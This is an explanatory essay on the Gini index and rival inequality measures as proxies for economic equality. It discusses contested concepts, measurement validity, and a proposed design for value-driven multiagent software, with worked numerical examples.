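# Choosing measurable proxies for contested social values: the Gini index as a stand-in for economic equality

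## Turning a value into a number: the basic ideas

The Gini index is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how unevenly income or wealth is spread across a group of people. It is 0 when everyone has the same amount and comes close to 1 when one person in a large group has everything. Economists and governments use it as a proxy for economic equality, and so do some researchers who design artificial agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions). A proxy is a quantity computed from observations and used in place of something that nobody can observe directly.

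Values such as equality are hard to replace with a number. People who favour equality disagree about what it requires, and may still disagree even when they know every income in the country. A formula cannot leave that disagreement open, so whoever picks one takes a position on what equality means, at least for the task at hand. An agent that uses the formula will act on that position.

### Values and the goals that ground them

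Survey researchers and designers of agents both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's account of values. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), written for the European Social Survey, lists six features of values. Values are beliefs tied to strong feelings. They refer to desirable goals, such as social equality. They hold across situations, whereas an attitude usually concerns a specific action, object or situation. Honesty, for example, may matter at work, in sport and among friends. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies, other people and events. They also rank values by importance, and the ranking differs somewhat between people and between cultures. How someone acts depends on a trade-off among all the values relevant to the action. Going to church, for example, may serve tradition and security but work against pleasure and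 novelty.

Schwartz sorts specific values into ten broad types. One type, universalism, is concern for the welfare of all people and of nature. It includes equality, social justice, a world at peace and protection of the environment. At this level of abstraction, equality has no unit of measurement or formula.

Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, start from this account and look for the part of it that a program can use. They work on multiagent systems, in which many agents, at least some of them software, interact under common rules. They observe that the same value leads to different goals in different contexts. In tax policy, equality can mean an effective redistribution of wealth, while between partners at home it might mean an even split of the chores. Montes and Sierra say that the concrete goal "grounds" the value in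 its context. Grounding is the concrete goal or formula that gives a value its meaning in one context.

They build their mathematics on these goals because we can observe how far a society has come towards a goal, but not towards the value itself. They also want the system's designer to keep complete control over what the value means, so a person defines equality beforehand and the agents in their model do not learn to interpret it for themselves. This makes somebody answerable for the definition, but it also means that the result depends a good deal on one person's reading of a disputed word.

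Such a program needs a way to compute equality because its data do not include a measure of it. In the model society that Montes and Sierra use as their example, the state of the world consists of each agent's wealth and the fifth of the population in which that wealth places the agent. To compare two states, or two tax rules that lead to them, the program needs a function that turns these data into a score. Montes and Sierra call this a semantics function, and their method requires one for every value. Its scores run from −1, for a state that strongly opposes the value, through 0 to +1, for a state that strongly promotes it. A designer can then add a satisfaction threshold, a score below which the agent counts the value as insufficiently met and has reason to act.

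### Why people who share the word disagree

Checking the facts can settle some disagreements. Two people may dispute whether an artist used oils or tempera, but they agree on what the words mean, so examining the paint can give the answer. The philosopher Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted this with a dispute over whether the picture is a work of art, where the two people disagree about the proper use of the term itself. He called concepts that give rise to such disputes "essentially contested", and his examples included art, democracy and the Christian tradition. He held that these disputes can be genuine even though no argument resolves them, because each side can support its use of the term with respectable arguments and evidence.

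He explained the idea with an invented championship. Several teams play a game like skittles, all bowling at the same objects. One team relies on speed, and others rely on direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points, official judges or fixed seasons, and "the champions" are simply the team that plays the game best. Each team's supporters believe their own team plays best, even when they concede that another currently has the largest and loudest following. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so all the teams need the same elements but give them different weights. They are competing over the criteria for the title as well as for the title itself.

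Gallie drew his conditions from this example. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit some valued achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, so that people can describe its worth by ranking the importance of its parts differently. The achievement must also be open to change as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can prescribe in advance. Finally, each party must know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some understanding of the others' criteria.

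Gallie himself raised the objection that the supporters may only be confused. If one group means "best at fast bowling" and another means "best at straight bowling", they have nothing left to quarrel about once they say so. He replied that all the teams derive their styles from a common exemplar, an earlier team or tradition whose play they all accept as the way to play the game. They weigh its features differently, but they are still trying to reproduce the same achievement.

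Economic equality meets most of these conditions. It has several parts that people can rank differently: what should be equal (income, wealth or opportunity), among whom, over what period, and how much a gap at the bottom counts relative to a gap at the top. However, someone can say that two people have equal incomes without praising anything, and nobody contests that use. It is also less clear than in the skittles game what the shared exemplar would be. The contest begins when incomes differ and somebody has to say which of two unequal distributions is closer to equality, and an agent needs a number to make that comparison.

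### The Lorenz curve and the Gini index

The usual way to picture a distribution of income is the Lorenz curve, which the economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. It plots the share of total income that the poorest x per cent of people receive, for every x from 0 to 100. If everyone has the same income, the poorest 20 per cent receive 20 per cent of the total, the poorest half receive half, and the curve is a straight diagonal. If incomes are unequal, the curve falls below the diagonal.

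The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published the index that bears his name in 1912. In terms of the curve, it is the area between the diagonal and the Lorenz curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. For a list of n incomes, sorted upwards so that x_1 is the lowest and x_n the highest, the formula is

G = Σ(2i − n − 1)x_i / (nΣx_i)

The weight 2i − n − 1 depends only on a person's position in the line. It equals the number of people below that person minus the number above, so incomes near the bottom enter the sum with a minus sign and incomes near the top with a plus sign.

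Take three people with incomes of 10, 20 and 30.

| Position i | Income | Weight (2i − 4) | Weight × income | Cumulative share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2 | −20 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 1 |

The products add up to 40. Total income is 60, and three times 60 is 180, so G = 40/180 = 0.222.

The Lorenz curve gives the same answer. It joins the points (0, 0), (1/3, 1/6), (2/3, 1/2) and (1, 1), and the area under it is 7/18. The area under the diagonal is 1/2, or 9/18, which leaves 2/18 between the two lines. Dividing 2/18 by 9/18 gives a Gini index of 0.222.

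Montes and Sierra also write the index in a third form, as the sum of the income gaps over all ordered pairs of people, divided by twice the squared number of people times the mean income. Here that is 80/360, or 0.222. This version is perhaps the easiest to interpret. If we draw two people at random, allowing the same person to come up twice, their incomes differ on average by 8.9, which is 44 per cent of the mean income of 20. The Gini index is half that percentage. As their semantics function for equality, they use 1 − 2G, which gives these three people a score of 0.556.

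If one of the three people had all 60 and the others nothing, G would be 0.667. The maximum for n people is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 only as the group grows. Doubling all three incomes leaves G at 0.222, so the index does not measure whether a group is rich or poor. When the index is applied to wealth instead of income, debts can make some entries negative, and the index can then exceed 1. Some publishers multiply it by 100. Other inequality measures weigh the same gaps differently and can rank two distributions in the opposite order.

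### From a concept to a measurement

Political scientists have long had to put numbers on disputed concepts such as democracy. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divided this work into four levels, and *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applied them to evaluating generative AI. The background concept is the full range of meanings people attach to a word. The systematised concept is the explicit definition a particular researcher adopts. The instrument is the procedure that produces numbers under that definition, and the measurements are those numbers. Wallach and colleagues illustrate the levels with an attempt to measure the amount of text a language model produces that demeans social groups.

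| Level | Economic equality among three people | Demeaning text, after Wallach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by economic equality | All social groups and all senses in which text can demean them |
| Systematised concept | Evenness of this year's income before tax, as the Gini formula defines it | The number of times certain patterns occur, such as equating a chosen group with an animal |
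| Instrument | Income records and a program that applies the formula | Annotators, written guidelines and a procedure for adding up their counts |
| Measurement | G = 0.222 | A count for each output |

The Gini formula is in the second row because Wallach and colleagues treat the rule for combining observations as part of the definition. In their scheme, choosing an index is therefore a decision about meaning, even though it may look like a technical step.

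A disagreement about values and an error of observation can change the result by similar amounts, but they arise at different levels. Suppose that the three people pay 30 per cent of their incomes in tax and share the proceeds equally. Their incomes become 13, 20 and 27, and G falls to 0.156. Someone who thinks that equality concerns what people have after tax will report 0.156, and someone who looks at earnings will report 0.222. Neither has made a mistake, because they differ over the systematised concept. Suppose instead that the richest person's income of 30 is recorded as 24. G is then 0.173, which is wrong by the researcher's own definition because of an error in applying the instrument.

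The remedies differ as well. In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review of AI-based measurement in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) separate the conceptual uncertainty of defining a construct from the statistical uncertainty of observing it. For the second, they describe a well-developed remedy, which is to label a random sample of cases carefully, use it to estimate the automatic method's errors, and correct the results. This procedure takes the definition as given. Similarly, an audit of the income records could correct the 0.173, but it could not settle the choice between 0.222 and 0.156, which depends on the definition.

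Adcock and Collier advise researchers to defend a definition with specific arguments that tie it to the purpose of the research, rather than claim that the background concept rules out all the alternatives. They add that the choice is limited, since a word's established meanings restrict which definitions other people will find plausible. Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. The choices about meaning then exist only in code and scoring rules, where policymakers, users and members of the affected groups have trouble examining them.

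### Reliability and construct validity

A measure is reliable if repeated use on the same thing gives consistent results. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept its users say it does. An income survey that never reaches the richest households can be highly reliable, giving nearly the same Gini index every time, and still consistently understate inequality. Adcock and Collier call such one-directional error bias and distinguish it from random error, which scatters the results and is the usual concern of reliability. Methodologists disagree on whether a measure with a lot of random error can count as valid if it is right on average. Adcock and Collier leave this question open and concentrate on bias.

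Correcting the survey would still leave open whether the Gini index of income captures economic equality. Dell and Rambachan distinguish "observational validity", the faithful application of a definition, from "construct validity", the match between the definition and the concept that the research question needs. Because the true value of equality can't be observed directly, researchers have to collect indirect evidence of this match, for instance that the measure moves together with other measures of equality and stays distinct from measures of different concepts. A supposed index of equality that mostly tracked national income would fail the second test.

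Schwartz describes a measure of values that had this kind of problem. A popular set of four survey items, devised by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, classifies people as materialist or postmaterialist by the goals they choose for their country. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of people in each class changed substantially. The jobs item yielded more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item did so when inflation was high. The answers partly reflected the state of the economy, although researchers read them as signs of deep-rooted orientations.

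*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) criticises language researchers for taking a convenient quantity, most often the geometric similarity between numerical representations of two texts, and calling it "novelty" or "creativity" without sufficient validation. A large distance between two papers may reflect a new idea or a different vocabulary. The Gini index has a much longer record of use than these text measures, but that record does not validate it for every purpose. Wallach and colleagues stress that evidence of an instrument's validity in one context does not automatically carry over to another. A designer who wants to apply the index to the wealth of a few software agents therefore needs a new argument for its validity there, even if it works well for comparing household incomes between countries.

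## An agent with the goal of economic equality: the 2023 proposal

In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) outlined an agent that uses the Gini index as a stand-in for economic equality. They objected that earlier designers of "moral" software had mostly used values as labels. A programmer would mark an option as fair, for example, and the program would read the mark but could not work out what made the option fair. The researchers proposed giving each agent an explicit goal for every value, so that it could also judge situations that nobody had marked beforehand.

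*Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* devotes one paragraph to its worked example, economic equality. The article calls itself a "blue sky paper" and reports no working agent and no experiment. Montes (2023), in a doctoral thesis of the same title, lists it as a position paper that had not been peer-reviewed. The rest of this section therefore discusses a design, and most of its consequences have to be worked out in theory.

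### From the value to the action

A person decides that equality matters in the context of wealth distribution and gives the agent a goal called "economic-equality", which grounds the value. The agent computes the Gini index of the wealth it perceives, and the index determines how true the statement "economic-equality" is on a continuous scale. If this degree of truth is below a satisfaction threshold, the agent has reason to act.

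A higher threshold means that the agent cares more about equality, and a person sets its value. Suppose that the degree of truth is 1 − G, where G is the Gini index, and that three people own 10, 20 and 30. The index is 0.222, so the degree of truth is 0.778. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 will count this distribution as too unequal, while an agent with a threshold of 0.6 will accept it, although both apply the same formula to the same distribution.

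Montes and colleagues give less guidance on what the agent should then do. They mainly have norms in mind, meaning rules that use rewards and punishments to make some changes in the environment more likely than others. An agent can estimate the outcomes of a proposed norm by formal analysis or simulation and check how far they satisfy its goal. A dissatisfied agent might look for a tax rule that would lower the index and try to win the other agents over through voting, argument or negotiation. They also want agents to use the same reasoning when deciding whether to obey a norm or break it, so a badly chosen formula could affect whether an agent obeys norms as well as its opinion of a tax.

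### Why degrees of truth

Goals in AI have traditionally been statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot has reached the door". A goal of this kind for equality would need a fixed limit, for example a Gini index of at most 0.3. The agent could not then recognise a fall from 0.9 to 0.35 as progress, because both values exceed the limit. Montes and colleagues considered such goals too crude for values, so they used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. A degree of truth differs from a probability because an agent that knows everyone's wealth exactly may still count "wealth is equally distributed" as only 0.7 true.

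The threshold reintroduces a sharp limit on when the agent acts. An agent with a threshold of 0.6 has reason to act at 0.59 but not at 0.61, though it can still compare two unsatisfactory states and choose the better one. Without a threshold, an agent with the goal of equality would have reason to keep acting until everyone owned exactly the same amount. The designer can also give each value its own threshold to represent the ranking of values in Schwartz's theory.

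For the thresholds, Montes and colleagues point to the "graded desires" of an older model. In *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, Casali, Godo and Sierra (2011) extended a common type of agent program, which stores beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI) separately, by attaching a number to each one. In their example, a software agent plans a holiday for María. Her desire to go rafting has degree 0.6, her desire to visit the mountains has degree 0.8, and her rejection of travelling more than 1,000 kilometres has degree 0.7.

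The analogy between the two designs is fairly loose. María either goes rafting or doesn't, so the statement is true or false, and the number measures how satisfied she would be if it were true. In the 2023 proposal, the statement has a degree of truth, and the threshold represents its importance.

Casali and colleagues also provide more machinery for deciding whether to act. Their agent looks for plans only when a desire is strong enough, and it avoids plans with consequences that the user strongly rejects. It then weighs benefit against cost. The strength of an intention depends on

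r × (u(d) − c)

where d is the degree of the desire, u(d) is the amount the user would accept to pay for its fulfilment, c is the cost of the plan, and r is the probability that the plan works. If María would pay 100 for a trip that costs 40 and has an even chance of satisfying her, the result is 30, which a further function converts to a scale from 0 to 1. A stronger desire can therefore justify a more expensive plan.

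A satisfaction threshold determines when the agent is dissatisfied, but it does not limit what the agent may impose on others to change the situation. Anyone who built the 2023 agent would have to add such a limit or rely on the agent's goals for other values to provide one.

### What the designer still has to decide

The Gini formula turns a list of numbers into one number. A person has to choose what goes into the list and how the agent should read the result.

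The first choice is what people should have equal amounts of. Montes and colleagues use wealth in their example. In the thesis's sample code, the agent collects incomes, and in a fishing game later in the thesis, Montes applies the index to the players' payoffs. These quantities can differ considerably. A retired homeowner may have a low income and a lot of wealth, while a newly qualified doctor may have debts and excellent prospects. Measuring consumption would give another ranking, and a list of people's present wealth does not show their opportunities.

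In his 1979 lecture "Equality of What?", the economist Amartya Sen argued that equal resources can leave people unequal in what they are able to do. A disabled person, for example, may need more money than others to move about as freely. Sen proposed comparing basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, to be adequately nourished and to take part in the life of the community. Suppose three people each have an income of 20, which gives a Gini index of 0. If one of them must spend 8 on transport, they have 12, 20 and 20 left, and the index rises to 0.103. The adjusted index still measures only money, while Sen's measure would have to include what the money enables each person to do.

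The designer also has to decide whose incomes to count. Suppose two villages have three people each, and everyone has an income of 10 in one and 30 in the other. The Gini index is 0 within each village and 0.25 for the two together. In Montes's sample code, the agent applies the formula to a list of every income it knows about, so a person missing from its data is left out even if no one decided to exclude them. Errors in the listed incomes are a separate problem.

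The index also depends on the period over which income is measured. If three people take turns earning 10, 20 and 30 a year, each has earned 60 after three years. The index is 0.222 in each year but 0 over the whole period. An agent that checks once a year could keep acting against an inequality that evens out by itself. But the three-year average may not be much help to someone who cannot pay the rent in a year of low income.

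Montes and colleagues say that a lower index satisfies the goal better, but they don't specify how to convert the index into a degree of truth. The simplest choice is 1 − G. A designer who thinks moderate inequality is a serious failure might prefer (1 − G)², which falls faster as inequality rises from zero. The table applies both formulas to four groups of three people, with a threshold of 0.6.

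| Wealth of the three people | G | 1 − G | (1 − G)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 20, 27 | 0.156 | 0.844 (passes) | 0.713 (passes) |
| 10, 20, 30 | 0.222 | 0.778 (passes) | 0.605 (passes) |
| 5, 20, 35 | 0.333 | 0.667 (passes) | 0.444 (fails) |
| 0, 20, 40 | 0.444 | 0.556 (fails) | 0.309 (fails) |

A society passes with an index of up to 0.4 under 1 − G, but only up to about 0.225 under (1 − G)². Most people would find it hard to say which conversion is correct, yet the choice determines whether the agent intervenes in the third group.

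The designer could cancel this effect by lowering the threshold for the squared version from 0.6 to 0.36. That no longer works once the agent averages degrees of truth over several possible outcomes, as it does in the thesis when it evaluates a norm. For example, one tax rule might be certain to lead to an index of 0.3, while another leads to 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability. Under 1 − G, both score 0.7. Under (1 − G)², the certain rule scores 0.49 and the uncertain rule 0.53, so the agent would choose the uncertain rule, which would probably surprise a designer who squared the formula to be stricter about inequality.

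Montes and Sierra's semantics function, 1 − 2G, ranks societies exactly as 1 − G does, but the change of scale affects which ones pass a given threshold. A threshold of 0.6 on their scale requires an index of 0.2 or less, so the group with 10, 20 and 30, which passed both tests in the table, would fail.

Whoever sets the threshold decides how much inequality is tolerable for everyone the agent affects, and that question is a large part of what people disagree about in a dispute over taxation. Montes and colleagues say that they are not yet concerned with how, or from whom, an agent's designer obtains the goals and their relative importance.

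### Equality as a relation between people

All these choices assume that economic equality depends on how much each person has. In her 1999 article *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejected that assumption and argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression and create a community whose members relate to one another as equals. On this view, distribution matters chiefly because people need certain resources to avoid domination and function as equal citizens. Anderson was much less troubled by further differences in income once everyone had those resources.

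The Gini index can fail to track her concern. A household may divide its money evenly, giving an index of 0, even though one partner controls every decision. Two colleagues with very different savings may treat each other as equals and have the same say in how their workplace runs. An agent that follows the index would leave the household alone and might try to redistribute the colleagues' savings.

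Montes and colleagues do not discuss Anderson, but their design suggests a reply. A grounding is meant to hold in only one context, so the Gini index would apply to questions about wealth, not to equality in general. People also keep control of the meaning, so they can replace the formula if they think Anderson is right.

They would not have to replace it with another index. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) represents a value as a branching structure that starts from an abstract concept and becomes more specific. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) explains that this structure ends in properties a program can assess. An earlier version of the 2024 paper, *A computational framework of human values for ethical AI* (2023), gives the example of a mutual aid community where fairness means that nobody asks for more help than they have volunteered.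 A program can check that rule, and the rule concerns how members treat one another. A designer who agreed with Anderson could use the same method and have the agent check whether every member has a vote on the rules.

I think the reply succeeds against the charge that the index misrepresents equality in general, but it is weaker within the context of wealth.

Anderson worries partly that money gives some people power over others, and that this power carries over from one context to another, as when a large fortune buys political influence. Montes argues for grounding values separately in each context, but foresees rules connecting the contexts, so that a value poorly satisfied in one could get higher priority in another. Montes leaves these rules to future work.

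Fixing the context also does not end disagreement about what a value means. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe a factory that pollutes a region and brings it jobs. One person defends the factory and another opposes it, both by appealing to the good of the community. Human control allows either of them to write the formula, but it does not settle which of them should.

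### Later work on what values mean

The thesis considers that two agents may understand equality differently. Montes enables an agent to evaluate a norm from another agent's point of view, using its beliefs about the other's information and the other's formula for each value. In the example game, two fishers, alice and bob, compete for fishing spots. Alice's formula for equality is 1 − 2G. She believes that bob divides the lower payoff by the higher one, doubles the result and subtracts 1, or assigns a score of −1 if the lower payoff is zero or negative.

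Montes computed the expected scores under three sets of rules. By default, the fishers may fight over a spot. Under "first in time", whoever wins the race to a spot may fish there. Under "first to announce", alice may claim a spot in advance, as long as she then goes there.

| Rules | Equality by alice's formula | Equality by the formula she attributes to bob |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 | −0.51 |
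| First in time | 0.76 | −0.15 |
| First to announce | 0.84 | 0.00 |

Both formulas put the rules in the same order, so the two fishers could agree on which set is best for equality but not on whether it is good enough. A threshold of 0.6 would accept two sets of rules by alice's formula and none by bob's. Much of the gap between their scores comes from the formulas. For payoffs of 10 and 20, alice's gives 0.667 and bob's gives 0. With two players and no negative payoffs, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.5, so alice's score never falls below 0. Some of the gap may also come from alice's belief that bob misjudges her payoff when they fish at different spots.

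In this example, Montes writes alice's belief about bob's formula into the program, so alice does not discover the formula herself. If the belief is wrong, she may propose rules that bob dislikes. Osman argues that systems should learn what a value means to the people concerned, either through dedicated studies or by observing behaviour. One reason is that researchers have produced many formulas for income inequality alone. In a hospital study that was still under way when Osman wrote, doctors were to judge whether treatments promoted principles such as justice, and an algorithm would search for the formulas that best fitted their answers.

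This changes the kind of control people have. In the 2023 proposal a person writes the formula and can read it, whereas in the hospital study doctors judge cases and the algorithm proposes a formula they may never have considered. That formula could represent the doctors' views better than a designer's guess, but they would have to inspect it to find out what they had in effect agreed to. They might also need to repeat the exercise, since Tzeng and Dignum warn that a concrete definition can become outdated as societies and people's experiences change.

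## The same incomes under different inequality measures

The two fishers in Montes's example used different formulas for equality but ranked the three sets of rules in the same order. Other formulas can produce opposite rankings from the same data. For example, suppose societies A and B each have five people and a total income of 100.

| | Poorest | Second | Third | Fourth | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
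| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 40 |
| B | 4 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 32 |

The Gini formula multiplies the incomes by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The products are −48, −24, 0, 48 and 160 in A, and −16, −32, 0, 56 and 128 in B. Both lists add up to 136, and dividing by 5 × 100 gives a Gini index of 0.272 for both. An agent that uses this index as its measure of equality would be indifferent between a tax rule that leads to A and one that leads to B.

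Many people would not be indifferent between A and B. The poorest person in B has 4, a third of the lowest income in A, but one person in A has 40 per cent of all the income. Other common measures give these two facts different weights.

| Measure | A | B | More unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.272 | 0.272 | Neither |
| Richest income divided by poorest | 3.3 | 8 | B |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.123 | 0.186 | B |
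| Theil index | 0.137 | 0.145 | B |
| Palma ratio | 0.83 | 0.80 | A |
| Hoover index | 0.24 | 0.20 | A |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.55 | 0.49 | A |
| Share of the richest person | 0.40 | 0.32 | A |

### Where the Lorenz curves cross

The measures disagree because the two Lorenz curves cross.

| Poorest share of the population | Share of income in A | Share of income in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 4% |
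| 40% | 24% | 20% |
| 60% | 36% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |

A's curve is higher on the left and lower on the right. The curves meet at the halfway point, where each shows 30 per cent of income. The area between them is 0.022 on each side of that point, so the differences cancel and the Gini indices are equal.

Changing B into A would take 4, 8 and 4 from the three people in the middle and give 8 each to the poorest and the richest. Giving 8 to the poorest person reduces inequality, and giving 8 to the richest increases it. Whether inequality rises or falls depends on how much weight the measure gives to each end of the distribution.

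When one Lorenz curve is above the other in some places and never below it, economists call this Lorenz dominance. All measures that meet three fairly mild conditions, set out below, then agree on which distribution is more equal. When the curves cross, some measures that meet all three conditions will disagree.

### The formulas and the judgements in them

When a unit of income moves from a richer to a poorer person without changing the order of incomes, the effect on the Gini index depends only on how many places apart the two people are in that order, not on how much each has. Moving 1 from the third person in B to the first lowers the index by as much as moving 1 from the fifth to the third.

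A designer can keep the ranks and change their weights. *Measuring economic inequality and risk* (Greselin and Zitikis, 2015) describes a family of such measures, the S-Gini indices, with a parameter α that can reflect different social preferences. When α is a whole number, suppose we draw α people at random, allowing repeats, and note the lowest income among them. The index is the average gap between this income and the mean, as a fraction of the mean. The ordinary Gini index is the case α = 2. With α = 3, the lowest income averages 12.9 in A and 11.6 in B, so the indices are 0.355 and 0.422. B is now the more unequal society, although the two tie on the ordinary Gini index.

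The Hoover index is the share of total income that would have to change hands to make all incomes equal. The mean is 20 in both societies. In A, two people are above it, by 4 and 20, so 24 of the 100 would have to move. In B, two people are above it by 8 and 12, so 20 would have to move. The index doesn't depend on how the shortfall is spread among the people below the mean. For example, one person who is 16 below the mean and another who is 4 below count the same as two people who are each 10 below.

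The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Squaring each person's distance from the mean gives large distances extra influence. The richest person in A contributes 400 of the 608 in that distribution's sum of squared distances, and the poorest person in B contributes 256 of 480. The standard deviations are 11.0 for A and 9.8 for B, so the coefficients are 0.55 and 0.49. A small transfer between two people with a given income gap has the same effect on this measure whether both are poor or both are rich, and the effect depends on the size of the gap.

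The Palma ratio divides the income share of the richest 10 per cent by that of the poorest 40 per cent and leaves out everyone in between. The top tenth of five people is half a person, so the calculation here uses two copies of each society. The richest of the ten people in A then has 20 per cent of the income and the poorest four have 24 per cent, for a ratio of 0.83. In B the shares are 16 and 20 per cent, for a ratio of 0.80. Greselin and Zitikis use average incomes instead of shares, which multiplies every result by four. Both versions rank societies identically, but a threshold set for one would be wrong by a factor of four if applied to the other.

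The generalised entropy measures let the designer decide which part of the distribution matters most. For n people with mean income μ, the formula is

GE(α) = Σ[(x_i/μ)^α − 1] / (nα(α − 1))

This α is unrelated to the S-Gini parameter. The measure is sensitive to the poorest incomes when α is low and to the richest when α is high. The formula is undefined at 0 and 1, so its limits are used there. The limit at 1 is the Theil index, the average of (x_i/μ) × ln(x_i/μ), which the economist Henri Theil adapted from information theory. GE(2) is half the square of the coefficient of variation.

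| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| GE(0) | 0.131 | 0.205 |
| GE(1), the Theil index | 0.137 | 0.145 |
| GE(2) | 0.152 | 0.120 |

The order reverses at an α between 1.1 and 1.2. A designer would struggle to find an ethical argument precise enough to justify choosing one side of that point over the other.

Atkinson's index starts from a question about welfare. If everyone had the same income, how low could it be before society was worse off than it is now? The answer is the "equally distributed equivalent" income, y, and the index is 1 − y/μ. To calculate y, somebody has to choose the inequality aversion ε:

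y = [(1/n) Σ x_i^(1 − ε)]^(1/(1 − ε))

At ε = 1, y is the geometric mean, so for A we take the fifth root of 12 × 12 × 12 × 24 × 40, which is 17.54. Dividing this by the mean of 20 and subtracting the result from 1 gives an index of 0.123. For B, y is 16.29 and the index is 0.186. By this standard, a total of 88 shared equally would be slightly better than A's 100, and a total of 82 shared equally would be slightly better than B's 100.

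The value of ε determines how much loss we accept when moving income from a richer person to a poorer one. Suppose a small amount moves from one person to another with half the income, and part of it gets lost on the way. The transfer is worth making if at least (1/2)^ε of it arrives, which is half at ε = 1 and a quarter at ε = 2. At ε = 0, nothing may be lost, because distribution then has no weight in the formula.

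B has the higher Atkinson index at every positive ε, but for other pairs the order depends on ε. Wei (2025), in *Measure of Morality*, asks whether (10, 10, 10, 1) or (10, 1, 1, 1) is worse with respect to equality. Wei notes that equalizing the second would require moving a larger share of the total, but finds something especially bad about the first, where one person bears all the disadvantage while the others live well.

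| | (10, 10, 10, 1) | (10, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.218 | 0.519 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 1 | 0.274 | 0.453 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 2 | 0.603 | 0.603 |
| Atkinson index, ε = 3 | 0.746 | 0.645 |

The two are exactly equal at ε = 2. Anyone who wants the index to reflect Wei's unease about the first distribution needs an ε above 2.

### The axioms

Economists have tried to narrow the choice by stating conditions, or axioms, that a good measure should meet. Nearly all measures assume anonymity, which means that only the amounts count. This leaves out who has each income and how they got it, which many people care about. *An axiomatic approach to the measurement of inequality of opportunity*, a 2026 article in *Economic Theory*, includes axioms about inequality among people with the same "responsibility characteristics", such as effort.

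The three conditions behind the result on Lorenz dominance are the transfer principle, scale invariance and population replication.

The transfer principle requires measured inequality to fall whenever income moves from a richer to a poorer person without reversing their order. Suppose the second-poorest person in B gives 4 to the poorest, so the incomes become 8, 12, 20, 28 and 32. The Gini index falls from 0.272 to 0.256. The Hoover index stays at 0.20 because both people are below the mean, and the Palma ratio stays at 0.80 because both are in the bottom 40 per cent. An agent that used the Hoover index or the Palma ratio would have no reason to support the transfer, although it doubles the lowest income.

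A scale-invariant measure stays the same when every income is multiplied by the same number. The variance fails this test. Wei illustrates the problem with a welfare score equal to a society's total income times 1 minus its variance. Six people with incomes of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 score 6.03, and six people with incomes of 1 each score 6. If all the incomes are ten times as large, the scores are about −902 and 60, so the order reverses. A change of currency could also reverse the order.

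Population replication requires two identical copies of a society, taken together, to be as unequal as one. The Gini formula used here meets this requirement. Some programmers multiply it by n/(n − 1) so that the maximum is exactly 1 even in a small group, but this version does not meet the requirement, because it gives 0.34 for A and 0.302 for two copies of A. The adjustment matters little for a country but could change the decision of an agent that compares groups of five and ten.

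Another condition is subgroup decomposability, which requires total inequality to be the sum of a part within groups and a part between them. If the three people with 12 in A form one group and the other two form another, the Theil index of 0.137 is the sum of 0.117 for the gap between the group averages and 0.020 for the inequality within the richer group.

The Gini index does not generally split in this way when the groups' incomes overlap. Suppose three people in a northern district have incomes of 10, 14 and 36, and two people in a southern district have 20 each, so both districts average 20. A new rule changes the northern incomes to 8, 17 and 35. The Gini index in the north rises from 0.289 to 0.300, and the south stays perfectly equal, but the index for all five people falls from 0.232 to 0.228. The rule in effect moves 2 units from the poorest northerner to the middle one, which raises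 the index, and 1 unit from the richest to the middle one, which lowers it. A transfer changes the index more when the two people are further apart in rank, and in the combined population both southerners rank between the middle and richest northerners. An agent trying to lower the index in the north would therefore oppose the rule, while an agent trying to lower it across both districts would support it.

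| Measure | Transfer principle | Scale invariance | Replication | Subgroup decomposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Theil and other generalised entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atkinson, ε above 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not as a simple sum |
| Coefficient of variation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Its square only |
| Hoover | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Palma | No | Yes | Yes | No |
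| Variance | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Atkinson index can be calculated from a generalised entropy measure, so if inequality rises in one group and all the group averages and sizes stay the same, the overall index rises too. The Gini index does not always do this, as the two districts show.

### Kolm and the size of the gap

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm criticised scale invariance in *Unequal Inequalities* (1976). His example was the agreements that ended the French general strike of 1968, which by his account raised all pay by 13 per cent. A labourer on £80 a month gained about £10 and an executive on £800 gained about £100. The Gini index does not change when everyone's pay rises by the same percentage, but the radicals who had started the protests felt cheated because they thought inequality had grown a great deal.

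Kolm proposed instead that inequality should stay the same when everyone gains the same *amount*. A simple measure of this kind is the absolute Gini index, which is the ordinary index multiplied by the mean income. Its value for society A is 5.44. If every income in A doubles, the ordinary index stays at 0.272 and the absolute index rises to 10.88. If everyone instead receives an extra 20, the ordinary index halves to 0.136 and the absolute index stays at 5.44.

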